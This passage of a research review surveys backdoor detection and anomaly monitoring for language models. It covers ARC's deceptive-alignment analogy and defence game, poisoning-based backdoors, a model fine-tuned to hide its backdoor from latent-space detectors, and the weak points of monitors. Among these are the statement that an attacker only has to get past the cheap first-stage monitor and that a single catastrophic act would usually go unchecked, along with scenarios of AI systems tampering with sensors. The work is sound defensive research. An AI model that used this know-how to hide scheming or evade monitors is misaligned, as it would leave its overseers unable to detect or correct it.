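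This is not a counterexample to the conjecture as Christiano described it, because the theorem compares two functions that give different outputs on x\*, while the conjecture is about one function that can reach the same output in two ways. A very simple program can also recognise the trigger by checking whether the input equals x\*, but the theorem implies that no efficient method can reliably find such a program from the scrambled circuit alone. As with the Fermat test, an efficient way to tell two cases apart can exist without being available to someone who has only the original calculation.

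In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precisely scrambled. ARC is more concerned about looser scrambling, since most trained networks are still largely opaque to the people who study them. However, developers can observe training, and a record of it might help with detection, much as the attacker's secret key would make detection easy in the theorem's construction. This is one reason ARC plans to build its explanations while a network is training.

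For decision trees, a simpler kind of function, Christiano and colleagues found a detector that directly uses the steps leading to the output. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input's bits until it reaches an answer. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, the trigger input will usually reach its answer only after many tests, so the detector flags inputs that take an unusually long path. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than one in a million random inputs reach an endpoint that is 30 tests deep. The detector needs no trusted examples and takes no longer than running the tree once.

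The same approach can fail on a logical formula. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input, the trigger. Every combination of values that any step of the formula can receive occurs on at least 1 in 8 random inputs, so a detector that examined each step separately would find nothing unusual. In an equivalent form of the formula, one part is active only on a tiny share of inputs, and the trigger is easy to recognise. Whether a detector can identify an unusual pathway may therefore depend on how the computation is written.

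### What else would fail

If two mechanisms cannot be told apart efficiently, the problem affects training a model to answer honestly as well as anomaly detection. Such training rewards honest answers, but a reward is useless if no feasible computation can produce the right answer. ARC points out that even with perfect labels for arbitrarily complex situations, gradient descent could not learn to report whether the diamond was safe, just as it could not learn to recognise primes if there were no efficient test for them.

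Interpretability would face the same limit. It can help when a distinguishing computation exists but nobody knows how to train for it. If no such computation exists, researchers could understand the predictor in every other respect and still not be able to tell whether a plan looked good because it worked or because it fooled the sensors.

Methods that use AI to help people judge other AI may also have this problem. In debate, for example, AI systems argue for and against an answer in front of a human judge. If the best predictions come from an opaque predictor, the debaters can't explain whether its forecast involves tampering. They could restrict themselves to predictions that people can follow, but the system might then be much less capable. ARC considers lower capability a better failure than tampering, though a large enough capability gap could still be catastrophic if other developers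 used the more capable system.

These consequences concern the worst case. Christiano thinks the problem might remain manageable for a long time, possibly even with AI systems considerably more capable than people. But a general solution would have to use some property of tampering beyond the fact that its mechanism is different. ARC's proposals to compare two sensors and to remove parts of a plan are attempts to find such a property.

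### Fallback options

One option is to make fooling the sensors harder than doing the task. Developers could install many independent sensors and use other AI systems to look for weaknesses. It might be enough to examine a record of actions and observations afterwards and reject anything that could result from tampering, even if this meant rejecting some honest plans. The sensors would then not need to detect every rebellion as it happened. Developers could also watch for attempts to delegate the tampering to another agent.

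Christiano has two worries about this. First, if a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, a successful AI rebellion could rewrite the file, however well the cameras were protected. Second, it would be frightening to rely on physical defences alone to stop highly capable AI systems that would tamper if they could, because one mistaken assumption or outside shock could make those defences fail.

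A less demanding aim is to make the sensors hard to fool by accident and then detect deliberate attempts. Even if the predictor can't distinguish tampering from success, the part of the AI that proposes actions might have to distinguish them. Finding a plan that fools many good sensors may require searching for ways to fool them, and that search could leave a recognisable trace. Christiano thinks this is the difficult step, because a system that proposes plans might also find successful ones without distinguishing why they succeed. But he has some hope that this is a different problem, because the primality example does not easily carry over to it.

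An AI could get around strong sensors by building another agent to fool them, and it might find this simple action by chance. The new agent would still have to tamper deliberately, so if deliberate tampering is detectable, it may be detectable in the new agent too.

The last option is to confirm that the AI "knows what's going on" and use detectors that work only under that condition. This would require a definition of knowledge, which nobody has. Developers could check whether the AI models the world in enough mechanical detail that a diamond must have more distinguishing features than primality does. They could also keep measuring how hard it is for the AI to answer questions about what is happening around it. If those questions became harder while its predictions of the camera footage stayed accurate, developers would have a warning that the detectors' assumption was starting to fail.

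## Whether such monitors can be evaded

Even if some feasible computation could always tell two pathways apart, a particular monitor might still fail when someone works to defeat it. The word "evasion" covers three separate questions:

- Can someone who chooses a model's inputs get unwanted behaviour past the monitor?
- Can training produce a model whose unwanted behaviour the monitor misses?
- Can a model evade the monitor unaided, when nobody has trained it or told it to?

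Training could make a model evade a monitor, either on purpose, if an attacker wants a backdoor to stay hidden, or by accident, if developers penalise the model whenever the monitor flags it. In studies since 2024, researchers have defeated some, but not all, latent-space monitors. They chose the inputs or did the training themselves, so these studies are not evidence that a model would evade a monitor unaided.

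*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether models can evade such monitors. Most of the 25 open-weight models tested had some control, though imperfect, over their own activations when instructed to use it. This does not show that models tend to use that control without instruction. To evade a monitor on its own, a model would also need a reason to hide, and its control would have to work against a monitor it might have little information about.

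### A game in which the defender moves first

A researcher who knows how a backdoor works can adjust a detector until it finds that backdoor. ARC therefore suggested a harder test in 2022, in which the defender must commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. If defenders reliably succeeded, ARC would consider this meaningful evidence that people can distinguish the mechanisms inside a model.

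The game in Christiano and colleagues' paper on backdoor defence has the same order of moves. The defender first fixes a strategy for detecting backdoors. An attacker who knows the strategy then chooses a distribution of inputs, D, and a function f from some class F. After a trigger x\* is drawn at random from D, the attacker chooses a backdoored function f\*, also from F, that differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D. The defender then receives, with equal probability, either f and a random input or f\* and x\*, and must say which.

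The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defense strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every possible attacker. Guessing wins half the time. This definition includes attackers nobody has thought of, whereas an experiment can only show that a detector beat the attackers it was tested against.

The attacker has to choose f before seeing the trigger because "inserting" a backdoor could otherwise mean removing one. Suppose each function in F outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew x\* could choose the f that outputs 1 only on x\*, then choose an f\* that outputs 1 only on another random input. Whether the defender received f or f\*, the function would output 1 on a random input unrelated to the one the defender was given, so the defender could only guess.

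### How much computation a defence needs

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of F, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. A class that can produce all 8 labellings of some three inputs, but not all 16 labellings of any four, has a VC dimension of 3. For a class with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest possible confidence is

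max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore be nearly certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, so for a network with 8 billion parameters the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in 8 billion.

Rarer backdoors are easier to defend against when the defender takes a vote among newly trained models. Each model learns from about 1/(5ε) examples, so the chance that its examples include any input affected by the backdoor is at most 1/5. Most of the models are therefore trained without any affected input, and the majority predicts what the original function would have done. If d = 10 and ε is one in a million, each model learns from about 200,000 examples, and with enough models the defender loses at most about 0.015% of games.

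In general, this strategy takes exponential time. A faster version exists if F is efficiently learnable, meaning a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in F from random examples to any desired accuracy.

An efficiently defendable class of functions is not always efficiently learnable, at least in an idealised setting where programs can consult a shared random function. To construct a counterexample, Christiano and colleagues start with essentially random functions. Any two of these differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find an f\* close enough to f. Christiano and colleagues then give each function one explicitly listed exception, which lets the attacker insert a backdoor, but the defender can read the function's description and check whether the input is the exception.

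The main theorems make different assumptions about the functions and the defender:

| Functions | Defender's time | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any class with VC dimension d | Unlimited | None | Best confidence is max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)) |
| Any efficiently learnable class | Polynomial | ε is small enough | Any confidence below 1 is possible |
| Boolean circuits of polynomial size | Polynomial | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | The defender does at most negligibly better than guessing |
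| Decision trees of polynomial size | About one run of the tree | Inputs are uniformly random and ε is small enough | Any confidence below 1 is possible |

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation is the method of scrambling circuits used in the impossibility result, and cryptographers showed in 2021 how to construct it from well-studied assumptions. In the impossibility result, f and f\* differ only on the trigger, so dε is tiny and a defender with unlimited time would almost certainly win. Whether a defender can efficiently protect much shallower circuits is an open question.

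### From a random trigger to a scheming model

Applying the game to a scheming model means treating training as the attacker. According to ARC, the basic difficulty is that an attacker without constraints always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic. The game requires a random trigger, while a scheming model would choose when to act by reasoning about its situation.

ARC thinks the condition on ε is plausible for a scheming model. If the model behaved differently from a trustworthy one on more than a tiny share of training inputs, the difference would show up often enough for training to remove it. But the voting strategy probably would not transfer, because it works by avoiding a random trigger, and new models trained from scratch could develop the same scheming as the original.

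ARC has more hope for defences like the one for decision trees, which examines how a function computes its output on a given input. A model might have a mechanism for determining whether it is in training, and a detector that identified this mechanism could flag a change in the mechanism's output. Few such defences exist.

ARC also suggests ways to make the game more realistic. The original function could come from training on a dataset, or the attacker could have limited compute. The attacker could choose the trigger, as long as it had some property that takes a lot of computation to check. The defender could also receive a record of the attacker's computation, as a stand-in for a record of training.

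### Backdoors installed through training data

The impossibility result applies to an attacker who can write the function directly. In many backdoor attacks, the attacker only adds examples with chosen labels to the training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker cannot plant a working backdoor whose trigger condition is computationally out of the defender's reach.

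A network with a working backdoor is also a classifier for triggers, since anyone can run it on an input and see whether the backdoor activates. The attacker produced this classifier by training on labelled examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and expect an equally accurate one. If the attacker's network responds to 95% of triggers and 1% of other inputs, the defender's classifier should flag about the same share of each. If no efficient algorithm can learn the trigger condition from examples, an attacker cannot install the backdoor by training on examples either.

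Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the trigger condition was learnable, but both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem requires the defender to have full access to the model and as many labelled triggers as the attacker used, but anomaly detection is meant for people who have no labelled anomalies. They might obtain some by testing the model or investigating an incident, but the theorem does not guarantee that they can. It also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or optimise the training inputs around a secret. It concerns recovering the trigger condition, so it does not guarantee that a latent-space monitor will detect anything unusual about a triggered input.

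### A backdoor trained to stay hidden

Keenan and colleagues provide a direct test of whether a different kind of detector can help when training has hidden a backdoor from latent-space monitors. They fine-tuned a language model to have a backdoor and to make it hard to detect from activations. The model behaved as intended on 100% of both normal and triggered prompts. These are the detectors' AUROCs on this model and, for comparison, on the model from their earlier experiments that responded to users who were software engineers:

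| Detector | Backdoor trained to stay hidden | Contextual trigger |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.660 | 0.554 |
| Variant of the Mahalanobis distance | 0.853 | 0.581 |
| Changes in nearest neighbours across layers | 0.910 | 0.761 |
| Autoencoder | 0.365 | 0.454 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.982 |

The latent-space detectors scored between 0.365 and 0.910 on the hidden backdoor. The autoencoder scored 0.365, which is worse than guessing, because it usually ranked triggered prompts as less anomalous than normal ones. Functional attribution, which compares how losses respond to changes in the weights, separated triggered prompts from normal ones perfectly.

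This shows that making activations look normal does not necessarily make every other internal measurement look normal. But the model was trained to defeat detectors of the latent-space kind, not functional attribution, so the two approaches were not tested under equal conditions. The result therefore does not establish that functional attribution is robust to an adaptive opponent, meaning one who knows the detector and designs the attack around it.

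Three of the four latent-space detectors did even worse on the contextual trigger, although nobody had trained that model to hide anything. Keenan and colleagues call this a form of natural obfuscation. The low scores on the hidden backdoor are therefore hard to attribute to the hiding alone. Isolating its effect would require a second model with the same trigger and the same amount of training, but no pressure to hide.

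Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that knowing about their detector could in principle help someone evade it. They published it anyway because they expect openness to help defenders more.

### Combining monitors

Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all their models and tasks, which is one reason to combine several. If two monitors each miss 10% of anomalies, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same anomalies. Combining monitors also produces more false alarms, since two that each flag 1% of normal inputs will together flag about 2% if their false alarms are independent.

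Keenan and colleagues hope that functional attribution makes different errors from latent-space detectors, but they leave measuring this to future work. Attribution and activation detectors were weakly correlated on quirky models, which offers some support for this, although that attribution method was different and simple combinations of the two did not help on average.

Two monitors that miss unrelated cases among ordinary anomalies may still miss the same cases under attack, because an opponent who knows both will look for these shared failures. Evaluating the pair requires measuring how much harder it is to defeat both monitors than either one alone, which error rates on existing backdoors do not show.

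A defender who has already caught some anomalies can also use functional attribution to compare a new input with them, as well as with trusted inputs, and treat a strong correlation with the known anomalies as suspicious. This would be most useful against repeated use of the same mechanism.

### A cheap monitor backed by a costlier one

Keenan and colleagues propose using a latent-space monitor to select inputs for functional attribution, which would greatly reduce the computation needed. If the monitor flags 5% of a million daily requests, and each attribution check takes 26 seconds, as it did on Llama, the checks would occupy about 15 H100 processors, instead of the 300 needed to check every request.

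Using a slower detector to check the inputs that a low-compute monitor flags works well against false alarms, because the detector can clear most of the flagged inputs. It works less well against evasion, because an attacker only has to get past the low-compute monitor.

One remedy is to also send a random sample of unflagged inputs to the slower detector. Sampling 1% would add about 9,500 checks a day, which would require roughly three more processors. Someone who evaded the first monitor 100 times would then have a 63% chance of facing at least one full check. A single catastrophic action would still have a 99% chance of going unchecked, so random checks are better suited to repeated misconduct than to one high-stakes act.

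### Keeping the monitor out of training

Erik asks whether training a model until a detector stops flagging its bad behaviour would teach it not to tamper with measurements or would just teach it to evade the detector. He expects the answer to depend on the details of the setup and on the detector.

In either case the number of flags falls, so the developer cannot tell from that number which one happened. Keeping the monitor out of training preserves its value as evidence and removes one way developers could accidentally produce an evasive model. But it does not protect against an outsider who chooses inputs or an attacker who deliberately trains a model to evade the monitor.

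It is hard to keep a monitor completely separate from model development. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags has selected for low scores, even though no flag entered the training objective. Repeatedly changing the training data until a monitor stops flagging the model has a similar effect. Both practices probably exert much weaker pressure than training directly against the monitor, and a developer could leave one monitor unused until a final check.

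This precaution conflicts with some of the more ambitious plans for anomaly detection. ARC wants developers to train models to avoid both causing catastrophes and being flagged, which makes sense only if the detector stays reliable during that training. Until someone has shown this for a particular detector, it is safer to use it only for monitoring and investigation.

### What a fair robustness test must specify

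*SoK*, a review of 183 papers, found that researchers almost never tested backdoor defences against attackers who knew about them. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small images, while only about 20% of the papers used the harder ImageNet-1K. Most evaluations used simple, visible triggers, and few reported running time or memory use.

A result about evasion is hard to interpret without the following details:

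- *The opponent's means.* The test should state whether the opponent controls the inputs, the training data or the weights, or whether the model is acting unaided.
- *The opponent's knowledge.* Someone who knows the detector, its threshold and the trusted set is much more dangerous than someone who knows only that a monitor exists.
- *The order of moves.* The defender should fix the detector and threshold first, and the opponent should then have a stated budget of computing time and attempts.
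- *The defender's resources.* These include the trusted set, any labelled anomalies, access to a batch of inputs, and the time available for each decision.
- *The conditions for success.* An evasion should count only if the unwanted behaviour still occurs and the monitor does not flag it. A model that has lost the behaviour has not evaded anything.
- *The comparison.* A matching model without any pressure to hide shows how much the detector's performance fell because of the evasion.

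Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a detection threshold that flags a fixed share of trusted inputs, such as 5%, or adjusting the threshold to the scores of recent inputs. The results of a robustness test should include how many anomalies the detector catches at the threshold chosen in advance, as well as its AUROC.

Testers should also repeat the experiment with several models and kinds of anomaly, and *SoK* recommends that every paper release its code. Even then, a hundred failed attempts at evasion would be evidence only about attackers who search in similar ways. Successful evasion is also limited evidence, because a monitor that a fully informed attacker can evade could still catch a model that has never been under pressure to avoid it. Erik points out that many direct attacks on detectors would be harder to defend against than some applications require, so he regards them as conservative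 tests.
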